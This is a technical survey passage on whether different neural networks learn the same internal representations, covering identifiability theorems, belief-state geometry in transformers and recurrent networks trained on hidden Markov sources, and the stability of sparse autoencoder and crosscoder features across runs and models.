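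Li and colleagues therefore require P to be smaller than the smallest gap between eigenvalues divided by 2κ, minus a small margin. Suppose two hidden states have eigenvalues 0.2 and 0.7, and κ = 2. The threshold is then just under 0.125. With P = 0.1, the first eigenvalue lies between 0 and 0.4 and the second between 0.5 and 0.9, so we can still tell the states apart. With P = 0.15, the ranges overlap.

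Below the threshold, and under further assumptions, the theorem shows that the hidden variables can be recovered exactly, up to an invertible transformation of all of them together. To separate the individual variables, Li and colleagues also assume that the variables are independent and that each is the only one shared by some group of measurements.

Above the threshold, a second theorem bounds the recovery error by (κP + κ̂P̂)/c, where κ̂ and P̂ are the learned model's values of κ and P, and c measures how strongly a change in the hidden variables affects the second block. The bound applies to the hidden variables as a group, not to each one individually.

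No perturbation is small enough to meet the threshold when hidden variables vary continuously, because infinitely many eigenvalues then lie in a bounded range and the smallest gap between them is zero. The paper's synthetic data use three continuous Gaussian variables, so the experiments test the learning method but can't confirm the threshold.

In those experiments, three blocks of three measurements shared a source of noise, and the researchers varied its strength to make the blocks more or less dependent. Their method is a variational autoencoder with a second encoder for the noise and a penalty that favours sparse mixing. With weak shared noise, its estimates of the hidden variables had a mean correlation of 0.87 with the true values, the highest of the methods tested. It also recovered the variables best when the shared noise was stronger.

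With more hidden variables, the method kept its lead over an autoencoder that wrongly assumes independent measurements, but both did worse:

| Hidden variables | Assumes independence | Models the dependence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| 18 | 0.47 | 0.61 |

The result also depends on tuning. Making the sparsity penalty ten times stronger lowered the mean correlation from 0.87 to 0.68.

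A classifier trained on the method's representation correctly identified 96.2 percent of new photographs from MSMT17, a collection of photographs of 4,101 people, compared with 93.1 percent for the autoencoder that assumes independence. The representation is therefore useful for recognizing people, but this result doesn't show that the method found the true hidden variables, because nobody knows what they are for these photographs.

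### Two learners with different wrong assumptions

Small violations of the assumption that mixing is linear or nearly isometric cause only small errors in the recovered factors, because the assumption excludes the swirl by a wide margin. Small violations of the three-block assumption also cause only small errors where its error bound applies. But small violations can cause large errors when the mixing is assumed to be a polynomial or piecewise linear function of unlimited complexity, because that assumption excludes the swirl by a margin too small to detect.

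Suppose one learner assumes linear mixing, another assumes locally isometric mixing, and both assumptions are slightly wrong. If each learner's estimates have a correlation of at least 0.995 with the true sources, the two sets of estimates must correlate with each other at 0.98 or higher. Different wrong assumptions can therefore lead to similar representations, as long as each is only slightly wrong and small violations cause only small estimation errors.

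No such guarantee exists when one learner uses polynomials and the other uses piecewise linear functions. Both can fit the data almost perfectly while one recovers the sources and the other recovers a swirled version of them. If they do agree, it may be because training favors the same solutions in both. Two autoencoders like the one that moved away from the swirl could agree closely and both fail to recover the sources.

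Nelson and colleagues call agreement between training runs statistical identifiability, and agreement with the true sources structural identifiability. They prove that two runs of the same model can have nearly matching hidden layers, without assuming that either is correct. The proof requires that the runs produce the same outputs and that the part of the network after the hidden layer changes small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. After the best rotation and shift, the hidden layers then differ by at most a constant times √(2L + L²). This bound shrinks slowly as L decreases, since the square root is 0.46 for L = 0.1 and 0.14 for L = 0.01.

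They also compared separately trained models. After the best rotation and rescaling, the representations differed on average by about 10 to 11 percent of their diameter for pairs of masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image, and by 21 percent for a pair of ResNet-18 classifiers. The models in each pair had the same training data and objective, and nearly always the same architecture, so the test provides little evidence about learners with different assumptions.

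These results complicate the capacity hypothesis about why larger networks converge. Buchholz and Schölkopf describe a trade-off between how many functions a model class can represent and how well the data identify the sources. A larger class can fit the data more closely, but it can also allow more spurious solutions, so the hidden representation may depend more on which solutions training tends to find.

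## Transformers and recurrent networks on data from a known source

When researchers build a source of sequences, they can calculate what an ideal predictor would have to track and then look for it inside trained networks. If they train networks of several designs on the same source, they can also see where the design changes the representation.

### Hidden Markov models and belief states

A hidden Markov model is a source that, at each step, moves to a state at random, possibly staying in the same one, and emits a token. An observer sees the tokens but not the states. Many of the experiments below use the Mess3 process, which has three states (A, B and C) and three tokens (0, 1 and 2). At each step, Mess3 moves to each of the other two states with probability x and otherwise stays where it is. It then emits its new state's token (0 for A, 1 for B, 2 for C) with probability α, and otherwise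 emits one of the other two at random.

A belief state is the probability distribution over the hidden states, given the tokens so far. It contains everything the past reveals about the future. Let T_z be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability of moving from state i to state j and emitting token z. By Bayes' rule, an observer with belief b who sees z should change it to

b′ = b T_z / (sum of the entries of b T_z).

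For example, let x = 0.15 and α = 0.6. Before any tokens, the three states are equally likely. If the first token is 0, we multiply their probabilities by 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and rescale, which gives a belief of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2).

Suppose the next token is 1. We first account for the move between states. The probability of A becomes 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.48, and B and C each get 0.26. Multiplying by the probabilities of emitting a 1 (0.2, 0.6 and 0.2) gives 0.096, 0.156 and 0.052. Dividing these by their sum, 0.304, gives the new belief, (0.316, 0.513, 0.171).

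We can plot each belief as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about A, B or C. Each token maps the triangle into a smaller region of itself. Because this happens again with every token, the beliefs for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. This arrangement is the belief-state geometry of the source.

### The predicted fractal in a transformer

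In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to predict the next token in Mess3 sequences. They recorded its 64 final-layer activations for every possible input sequence and fitted a linear regression from the activations to the correct beliefs. The regression's outputs reproduced the fractal, although the network had seen only tokens.

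A regression with 64 inputs might produce the desired shape from almost any data, so the researchers ran several controls. When they shuffled the beliefs among the input sequences, the regression mapped every input to the centre of the triangle. A regression fitted to 20 percent of the inputs still worked on the other 80 percent. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, so it did not come from the architecture alone.

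In Mess3, different beliefs always give different probabilities for the next token, so a network could show much of the fractal just because it predicts the next token well. To test for more than next-token prediction, Shai and colleagues used a source that emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if exactly one of the two was 1. An observer who knows the first random bit was 0 and one who knows it was 1 both give the next bit even odds, but they expect different pairs of bits to follow.

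The transformer represented such beliefs differently. Distances between its representations matched distances between the true beliefs closely (R² = 0.95) and distances between next-token predictions poorly (R² = 0.31). However, this geometry appeared only in the combined activations of all layers. It was missing from the final layer, probably because that layer needs only enough information to predict the next token.

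### Recurrent networks and more compact descriptions

A recurrent network reads one token at a time and computes its hidden state, a list of numbers, from the previous hidden state and the new token. This computation has the same form as the Bayesian update. A transformer instead processes all positions in parallel. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, compared a transformer with three recurrent designs: a plain recurrent network, and the LSTM and GRU, which have gates that control what the network keeps. All had four layers of 64 units. On Mess3, the same linear method recovered the fractal from each.

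They also used sources that no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can reproduce. One of these, the Bloch Walk, emits four tokens, and an ideal observer can predict it with only two numbers, which start at (0, 0). A token 0 moves them to (0, 0.27), which raises the probability of another 0 from 25 to 26.9 percent. If a 2 comes next, the numbers become (0.27, −0.26), and a 1 becomes more likely than a 0. The two numbers describe a qubit, the simplest quantum system, rather than the probabilities of hidden states. Another source, the Moon process, has no finite quantum description either, but it can be described in three dimensions.

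The networks still ran on ordinary computers. Their activations can take any real value, including negative ones, so they don't have to encode probabilities of hidden states.

Riechers and colleagues tested whether the networks had learned these compact descriptions or an ordinary approximation based on the last three tokens. For the Bloch Walk, the approximation has 64 states, enough to fill a layer. After a linear map, the angles between activations in both transformers and LSTMs matched those in the compact descriptions with an R² of 0.99 to 1.00, compared with 0.42 to 0.56 for the approximation on the quantum source and 0.36 on the Moon process. Untrained networks fitted the compact descriptions much worse.

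The paper concludes that the geometry is universal across architectures. This holds for the part of the activations that the regression selects. The method fits a separate map for each network, using all four layers at once, and leaves out the rest of the activations.

### What one attention layer can add up

The exact update is recursive because each new belief depends on the previous one. A single attention layer has no previous belief to update and can only add up contributions calculated separately from each earlier token, so on its own it is a misspecified model class for this task. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) works out what such a layer should compute instead.

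Suppose an observer has seen only a single 0. Its belief is then (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), which differs from the starting belief by (0.267, −0.133, −0.133). This information goes out of date as the source changes state. At each step, the source stays in its state with probability 1 − 2x and moves to each of the other two with probability x. Each step therefore multiplies the difference between two states' probabilities by (1 − 2x) − x, or 1 − 3x. At x = 0.15, this factor is 0.55.

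If we calculate such a correction for every token and add them all to the starting belief π, we get the constrained belief

c = π + Σ (1 − 3x)ⁿ (pₙ − π),

where n is how many places back a token lies and pₙ is the belief of an observer who has just seen that token and no others. The table compares c with the exact belief for x = 0.15 and α = 0.6.

| Tokens so far | Exact belief in A, B, C | Constrained belief in A, B, C |
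| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.600, 0.200, 0.200 | 0.600, 0.200, 0.200 |
| 0, 1 | 0.316, 0.513, 0.171 | 0.347, 0.527, 0.127 |
| 0, 0 | 0.735, 0.133, 0.133 | 0.747, 0.127, 0.127 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.788, 0.106, 0.106 | 0.827, 0.086, 0.086 |
| A long run of 0s | 0.818, 0.091, 0.091 | 0.926, 0.037, 0.037 |

The constrained belief gives repeated evidence too much weight. In the exact update, another 0 raises the probability of A by less when A is already likely, but in the sum every 0 adds the same amount.

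This predicts what attention should do in a trained network. The weight on a token should be multiplied by 0.55 with each step of distance, falling to about 5 percent of its original size after five steps. The vectors that attention adds should point towards the corners of a triangle, one for each token. Piotrowski and colleagues found both patterns in one-layer transformers. The attention weights depended almost entirely on distance, although in principle they can also depend on the tokens themselves. The theory predicted the wrong direction for the input vectors at the first two positions, and the researchers do not yet understand why.

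The activations just after attention formed a fractal that matched the constrained beliefs and looked clearly different from the fractal for the exact beliefs. The next layer, a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately, transformed this fractal into a close match for the exact beliefs. The transformer reached a nearly ideal representation, but its architecture made it compute an approximation first.

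The match after attention was best for α between 0.2 and 0.6. At x = 0.15, the constrained beliefs are valid probabilities for every sequence only if α is between about 0.18 and 0.63. Outside that range, some fall below 0 or rise above 1, which may partly explain why the match is worse there.

The architecture matters more when x is above 1/3. The factor 1 − 3x is then negative, so a token's contribution should change sign with every step. Attention weights can't be negative, and a transformer with one attention head (one set of attention weights) learned an incomplete geometry and predicted worse. A transformer with two heads could use one for positive contributions and the other for negative contributions, and its geometry closely matched the exact geometry. Adding the second head enlarged the model class and removed most of the approximation error.

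### Which layers should agree

Given these results, transformers and recurrent networks should have the same representations, up to a linear map, in layers near the output, provided both predict well and the next token depends on every distinction between beliefs. Their representations should not generally match just after a transformer's first attention layer, because a recurrent network can carry its belief forward from one token to the next and does not need the constrained sum. The final layer is also a poor place to look for the shared geometry with a source like the two random bits and their combination.

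Riechers and colleagues found that early layers matched the ideal geometry less well than later ones in both transformers and LSTMs, which fits this prediction. But they did not test whether the early layers of the two designs differ from each other as predicted, and Piotrowski and colleagues studied only transformers.

Common similarity measures could easily miss such a difference. For Mess3 with the settings in the table, linear CKA between the exact and constrained beliefs is 0.99 over all two-token sequences and 0.98 over all three-token sequences, with each sequence weighted by its probability. The two fractals look different because their fine details differ, and CKA gives fine details little weight. A linear regression from the constrained beliefs to the exact ones would also fit very well.

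### When architectures do not agree

In all these experiments, each network learned a single source, whose rules it could store in its weights. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) made the task harder by generating a new hidden Markov model, with five states and five tokens, for every sequence. Each sequence began with a description of that model's rules, which the network had to read and apply.

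Transformers learned this almost perfectly. On sequences of the length used in training, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions and the exact ones was about 0.0001. Mamba, which passes a state from token to token and lets each token control the update, also succeeded. Its final layer formed five clusters, one for each hidden state. LSTMs failed, although they had more adjustable weights than the transformers or Mamba.

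Agarwal and colleagues attribute the failure to the LSTM's design, which they think can accumulate evidence about something fixed but can't update an estimate of something that changes. That can't be true in general, because LSTMs tracked changing hidden states in the experiments with a single source. The difficulty seems to be applying rules that are new each time. The experiment also doesn't show whether some setting of the LSTM's weights would work and training failed to find it. Either way, agreement between architectures on an easy source does not guarantee agreement on a harder one.

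### A preference for separate parts

Training can also lead a network to an approximation that its architecture does not impose. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent sources so that each token encoded all five outputs. A single belief about the combined state varies in 242 dimensions, whereas five separate beliefs, one for each source, need ten and lose no information as long as the sources remain independent given the tokens. The transformers learned the separate beliefs and represented them in nearly perpendicular subspaces of their activations, even when their layers were wide enough for all 242 dimensions.

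The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones, which makes separate beliefs inexact. Suppose a token suggests that two hidden switches are both on, but the token might be noise. Either both switches are probably on or the token reveals nothing, so the observer's beliefs about the two switches should be correlated, which a separate probability for each switch can't represent.

At every noise level, the transformers' representations still settled into about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. When there was a lot of noise, the representations later spread into more dimensions and the predictions improved. Two transformers compared early in training could therefore have closely matching representations because of a shared bias, even though both representations would later change.

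Recurrent networks only partly showed the same preference. The researchers could read all five beliefs from every network with a linear map, but the activations of wider plain recurrent networks, and of LSTMs even at smaller widths, varied along more directions than those of the transformers. A measure that weights directions by their variance could therefore show substantial differences between the networks, even though the same beliefs can be read linearly from all of them.

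### A theorem about machines that behave almost alike

Trained networks never predict a source perfectly, so a theorem about shared representations must allow for errors. Cifuentes (2026) proves such a theorem in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* by treating a layer's computation as a transducer, a machine with internal states that takes an input at each step, changes state and emits an output. A hidden Markov model is a transducer without inputs. A transducer's observable behaviour is the probability of each output sequence given each input sequence.

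Machines with the same behaviour can have different numbers of states. One machine might emit 0, 1, 0, 1 by alternating between two states, and another by cycling through four. Merging the two states that emit 0 and the two that emit 1 turns the larger machine into the smaller one. If every machine with a given behaviour can be reduced to the same smallest machine by merging states, that smallest machine is their minimal common model.

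Ordinary transducers don't always have a common model, and Cifuentes gives an example in which none exists even if the reduction may introduce large errors. Linear transducers always have one. Their state is a vector, and each combination of input and output multiplies it by a fixed matrix. To find the smallest linear transducer, we make a table with a row for every possible history and a column for every possible continuation, and enter the probability of the history followed by the continuation. The rank of this table is the number of coordinates the state vector needs. The rank is three for both Mess3 and the Bloch Walk, even though the Bloch Walk would need infinitely many hidden states.

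The main theorem assumes that this rank is finite. Suppose a learner's behaviour differs from the source's by at most ε, and ε is below a threshold that depends on the source. A linear map then turns the learner's smallest machine into the source's smallest machine, with an error of at most 2Γε in the starting vector, in each update and in the readout. The constant Γ depends only on the source and the histories and continuations we use to calculate it. If two networks are both within the threshold, their smallest machines map approximately onto the source's, even if their errors come from different architectures.

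The constant Γ can be large. It is about 181 for Mess3 with x = 0.15 and α = 0.6 when the histories are the three single tokens and the continuations are the empty string, 0 and 1. To guarantee an error below 0.1, ε would have to be below 0.0003.

The theorem also defines ε strictly, as the largest difference between the distributions of output sequences at any length, so small errors build up over long sequences. For a fair coin and one that lands heads 51 percent of the time, the difference is about 0.08 after 100 tosses and 0.68 after 10,000, and it approaches its maximum of 1 as the number of tosses grows. The proof would work with a weaker condition, that no single sequence's probability differs by more than ε. The two coins meet that condition with ε just above 0.01.

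Cifuentes proves a similar result for predictive transducers, whose states, like belief states, contain only information that the history already reveals. But the result requires a minimum difference between the predictions of any two distinct states. Mess3 doesn't meet this requirement because its fractal contains beliefs that are arbitrarily close together. The result also needs a stricter measure of similarity between sources, one that gives unlikely histories as much weight as likely ones. This is because two sources can behave almost identically overall and still have very different predictive machines if they differ greatly after one very unlikely history.

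Neither theorem shows that networks contain such machines. Cifuentes assumes that they do, and knows of no experiment that has found a linear transducer in a network. The Bloch Walk results are close to such a finding, since the vectors that Riechers and colleagues recovered are the states of such a machine after rescaling. The bound also covers only the smallest machines, but a real layer usually contains more information than its predictions need. There is no uniform bound on the error for larger machines.

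### From known sources to natural text

Nobody knows the hidden states behind natural text, if it has any that a model could list. Jerpelea (2026) therefore added a known hidden variable to generated text in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*. The language model Gemma-2-2B generated ordinary text while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight directions at each token. The directions were arranged in a ring. From one token to the next, the active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise changed to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on the text.

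An ideal observer who knew the rules and had access to Gemma could identify the active direction 76 percent of the time. A linear map from the new transformer's activations identified it 58 percent of the time and predicted the ideal observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.49, far below the near-perfect matches on small sources. Much of this fit did not depend on learning how the hidden state moves. A control network, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents.

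The remaining 0.08 is probably due to learning the ring, because the two networks performed equally well on the part of each document before the first change of direction. The transformer's average activations for the eight directions also contained a circular pattern with the directions in the right order. That order fitted better than the other 2,519 possible orders, and the pattern accounted for 38 percent of the variation between the averages.

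Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for triangles and similar shapes in Gemma-2-9B, a model trained on real text with no planted structure, and found 13 candidate groups of features. In five of them, a token's position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did, at least in some parts of the shape. The paper gives inconsistent accounts of whether one of three random control groups also passed this test.

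Moving the activations towards a corner changed the text as expected in only one of the five groups. That group scored 0.42, not far above a control group's 0.36. Levinson regards the results as preliminary because, without known hidden states, nobody can check whether a shape represents beliefs or just several related features of the text.

Both studies looked for belief states only in transformers, so it remains untested whether a recurrent network trained on the same text would represent the same hidden variables.

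## Sparse autoencoders: when the tool of comparison is misspecified

Levinson looked for belief states among the features, or learned directions, of a sparse autoencoder. Researchers use these features to identify the concepts a network represents. If two language models each have a feature that is active on city names, they seem to share that concept, which a similarity score alone could not show. But a sparse autoencoder is a trained model with a limited model class. If that class is misspecified, the autoencoder may learn different features from two networks whose representations are identical.

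### How a sparse autoencoder works

The encoder takes a vector of activations h and computes a strength zᵢ for each feature. It forms a weighted sum of the activations and applies a rule, such as ReLU, that sets many strengths to zero. The decoder multiplies each strength by the feature's direction dᵢ and adds up the results, which gives the reconstruction ĥ = Σ zᵢdᵢ (leaving out constants). Training minimizes the average of

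‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ,

where the penalty λ favours reconstructions with few active features. A common variant, TopK, has no penalty and instead keeps only the k largest strengths for each input.

The set of directions, called the dictionary, usually has many more features than the layer has units. Suppose a layer with two units represents three concepts by the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. The encoder takes the inner product of the activations with each direction. For an input that contains only the first concept, the inner products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so ReLU leaves one feature active and the reconstruction is exact. If the first two concepts occur together, the activations are (0.5, 0.87). Both features get a strength of 0.5 instead of 1, so the reconstruction has half the correct length. In this example, the method works only if the concepts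 rarely occur together.

A sparse autoencoder assumes that concepts are directions, that few are active at once, and that a dictionary of the chosen size can represent them all. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) contrasts the first assumption with methods that treat concepts as points and reconstruct each activation as a weighted average of a few landmarks.

### Which concepts each design can find

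Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) show in *Projecting Assumptions* that the encoder's rule adds its own assumptions. They look at the region of activation space where a feature is active, because a feature can isolate a concept only if this region can take the concept's shape.

| Design | Region where a feature is active | Assumption about concepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU, and JumpReLU (ReLU with a learned threshold) | One side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates each concept from all the others |
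| TopK | Pyramids with their tips at the origin | Concepts differ in angle and all have the same number of dimensions |
| SpaDE, the paper's own design | Near a landmark point | Distance separates the concepts |

"Projecting Assumptions" tested the assumption about boundaries on clusters of points in a plane, where no straight line could separate the clusters near the origin from the rest. It scored each feature by F1, which is 1 if a feature is active on every example of a concept and on nothing else. ReLU and JumpReLU features reached 1 for a cluster far from the origin but never exceeded 0.5 for one near it. TopK features scored fairly low on both clusters, and SpaDE features reached 1 on both.

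Another test used five clusters with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80 percent of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension. The other designs could use more features for the larger clusters.

Hindupur and colleagues built these clusters to violate the assumptions, so the results show what can go wrong but not how often it does. They found milder versions of the same problems in a small transformer trained on an artificial language and in the vision model DINOv2. SpaDE can also fail if distance doesn't separate the concepts.

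### Features that belong to the tool

Suppose a network represents the time of day as a position on a circle, and the dictionary has room for three features there, with one active at a time. The best three directions are 120 degrees apart, which leaves an error of 29 percent of the squared length. Rotating all three by the same angle doesn't change the error, so no single dictionary is best. One training run might produce features for midnight, 8 a.m. and 4 p.m., and another features for 4 a.m., noon and 8 p.m.

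Each of these features would have a clear description, but none of the six times is special in the network. The closest features from the two runs are 60 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.5. A researcher who required a cosine of at least 0.7 for a match would find no shared features, even though both runs analysed the same network. If the runs had analysed two networks with identical circles, the researcher might wrongly conclude that the networks divide the day differently.

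Both dictionaries cover the same plane, so comparing the planes would reveal the agreement. A larger dictionary would also help. With 12 features spaced evenly around the circle, each feature from one run would be at most 15 degrees from a feature in the other, where the cosine similarity is about 0.97.

### One network, many autoencoders

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much the features an autoencoder learns depend on its random starting weights. They trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 features each on the same layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, using the same data in the same order. They then paired the features one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once for the encoder weights and once for the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it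 the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

Only 42 percent of the features were shared. The figure was 30 percent for a dictionary of 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, a much larger language model. Even with nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia layer, about 35 percent of the features in any one had no match in the other eight.

Many features without a good match still had clear descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the feature paired with it in the other run responded to fragments of words, and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, rather than a list of the features the network uses.

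Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active features reduced it. The effect of dictionary size is the opposite of what happens on the circle, so arbitrary rotations of a few features can't fully explain the differences. Paulo and Belrose attribute them to the many local minima of the loss. If they are right, optimization error contributes as well as misspecification.

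In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the starting weights. For each feature in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 autoencoders had a feature whose decoder direction matched it with a cosine of at least 0.7. The average was about 75 percent. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42 percent, partly because their matching rule used only the decoder, although the networks and layers also differed. Because the matching rule affects the result, *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both a loose count and a strict one.

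In the table, a feature is stable if it reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 percent.

| Design | Average number of active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
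| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

ReLU was the most stable design but explained the least variance. Its stability doesn't show that its features are correct.

Stability also falls as k rises. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found a larger drop, with about 64 percent of features stable at k = 64, 56 percent at k = 128 and almost none at k = 256. The circle suggests one reason. With two active features and freely chosen strengths, any three directions with gaps of less than 180 degrees could reproduce every point exactly, so many more dictionaries would fit equally well. A real encoder can't choose strengths that freely, but a larger k still gives it more ways to divide the same activations.

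Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, but the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8 percent. These features were active less often than stable ones and mostly responded to details such as punctuation or parts of words. Even removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions.

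The unstable features from different runs occupied much the same subspace. The main directions found in one run accounted for the unstable features in another run almost as well as that run's own main directions did. To test whether a shared subspace was enough to cause instability, Gerasimov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run. This supports the explanation that unstable features are arbitrary directions within a shared subspace, although the researchers don't claim it covers every unstable feature in GPT-2.

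### Matching features across networks

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with a Mamba model of similar size trained on the same text. Directions in two networks have no common coordinates, so the team matched features by when they were active. They ran both models on a million tokens and, for each Pythia feature, found the Mamba feature whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. They also made two comparisons that didn't involve Mamba.

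| Comparison | What differs | Average best correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same Pythia model, new autoencoders | Autoencoder seed | 0.81 |
| Pythia model trained with another seed | Autoencoders and chance in training the model | 0.76 |
| Pythia and Mamba | Autoencoders, chance and architecture | 0.74 |

Changing only the autoencoder's seed lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.81. Retraining the model lowers it by another 0.05, and changing the architecture lowers it by a further 0.02, to 0.74. Without the other two rows, 0.74 could be mistaken for evidence that the architectures differ considerably.

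The effect of architecture may be somewhat larger than that. Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12, and each layer had its own dictionary of the same size, so each Pythia feature had twice as many candidates for its best match. The strongest matches were also mostly simple features, such as one active on a single word. Any network that reads the same tokens could have these. More complex features mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Matching features also don't imply identical mechanisms, since Wang and colleagues found that Mamba often stores information about a token at the next token's position.

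Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether features matched across models also have similar relations to each other within each model. They paired features by activity and compared how the decoder directions were arranged. For middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings, and RSA was 0.195, compared with 0.0004. The decoder directions are therefore more similar up to a linear map than in the distances between them.

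These scores describe a selected minority of the features. Lan and colleagues removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs with no important token in common, and cases where several features had the same partner. This typically left about 20 percent of the pairs. When they used their own autoencoders, trained on 100 million tokens instead of about 8 billion, only 2 to 4 percent remained, so the amount of apparent sharing depended heavily on how well the autoencoders were trained.

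### One dictionary for several networks

Joint training avoids the matching step. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained one dictionary of 6,144 features on three vision models: DINOv2, SigLIP and a transformer trained to classify ImageNet photographs. At each step, the encoder for one randomly chosen model computed the feature strengths, and each model's decoder used them to reconstruct that model's activations. The loss was the sum of the three reconstruction errors.

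Over 1,000 features were active about equally often in all three models, and the features that contributed most to the reconstructions tended to be active in all three at once. Some features were active only in DINOv2, including ones for converging lines and tilted views.

But as Thasarathan and colleagues acknowledge, the loss favors shared features, because a feature that helps reconstruct three models reduces the loss more than a feature that helps reconstruct only one. They found that only 23 to 38 percent of the joint features had a counterpart, with a cosine above 0.5, in an ordinary autoencoder trained on the same model, and they suggest that joint training discovers features that separate training misses. Joint training may also create some of these features, and even ordinary autoencoders learn different features from each other.

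Joint training can make two models appear to share a feature when they don't, because their activations only have to vary together on the training inputs. In the earlier example, one network recognizes yellow bananas by colour and the other by shape. A single feature could predict both networks' activations, with a colour direction in one decoder and a shape direction in the other. The feature would look like a shared concept, but a green banana would activate it only in the network that uses shape.

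Crosscoders, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced, allow another kind of apparent sharing. A crosscoder adds up the encoder outputs from all the networks or layers before computing a single set of strengths:

f = ReLU(Σ Wₘaₘ + b),

where aₘ contains the activations of network or layer m. Each one has its own decoder. A feature can therefore take all its input from one network and still help to reconstruct another. *fmxcoders* reports this pattern across the layers of a single transformer. The decoders spread each feature over many layers, but on average only one or two layers determined when it was active.

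### False differences

Crosscoders can also make shared concepts look exclusive to one network. The original version penalizes each feature by λ times its activation times the sum of the lengths of its decoder directions. Suppose λ = 0.4 and a concept has a strength of 1 in a chat model and 0.15 in the base model it was fine-tuned from. The loss is lowest when the crosscoder reconstructs the concept in each model at its true strength minus λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. The concept then gets a strength of 0.8 in the chat model and 0 in the base model, so it looks like something the chat model learned during fine-tuning.

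*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) found this error and a related one in a comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. In the related error, the crosscoder uses separate features for the same concept in the two models. The penalty is the same for two separate features as for one shared feature, so it does not favor combining them. Some pairs of features, each supposedly exclusive to one model, had identical directions.

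To detect such cases, Minder and colleagues took each feature that seemed exclusive to the chat model and found the scaling factor with which it best reconstructed the base model's activations. They divided this factor by the corresponding one for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, while a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. Many of the 3,176 features that the original crosscoder labelled as exclusive failed this test. A crosscoder that limits the number of active features, instead of penalizing their strengths, largely avoided both errors.

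*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) addresses the opposite bias. In a standard crosscoder, a feature's length is almost never exactly zero in either model, because all features help minimize a joint loss. The paper therefore reserves some features for each model and fixes their directions at zero in the other. Researchers still have to check what these features represent, because Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features exclusive to one model tend to be active often and respond to several unrelated things.

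### Translation and matching concepts

Dhimoila and colleagues argue that much of the confusion comes from using "alignment" for different properties. Translation means the features computed from one network can reconstruct the other network's activations. Concept consistency means the same input activates the same features in both. Each can hold for individual inputs or only for the overall distributions, as when two networks activate a feature equally often but on different photographs.

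They trained autoencoders on the same kinds of vision model as Thasarathan and colleagues did, and added loss terms for different properties. Their scores combine reconstruction with tests of whether altering or reading out features in one network has the expected result in the other.

| Training method | Translation | Concept consistency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate autoencoders | 0.14 | 0.00 |
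| Reward for translation | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Reward for concept consistency | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Rewards for matching distributions only | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| The same, plus rewards for both properties on 1% of the inputs | 0.73 | 0.80 |
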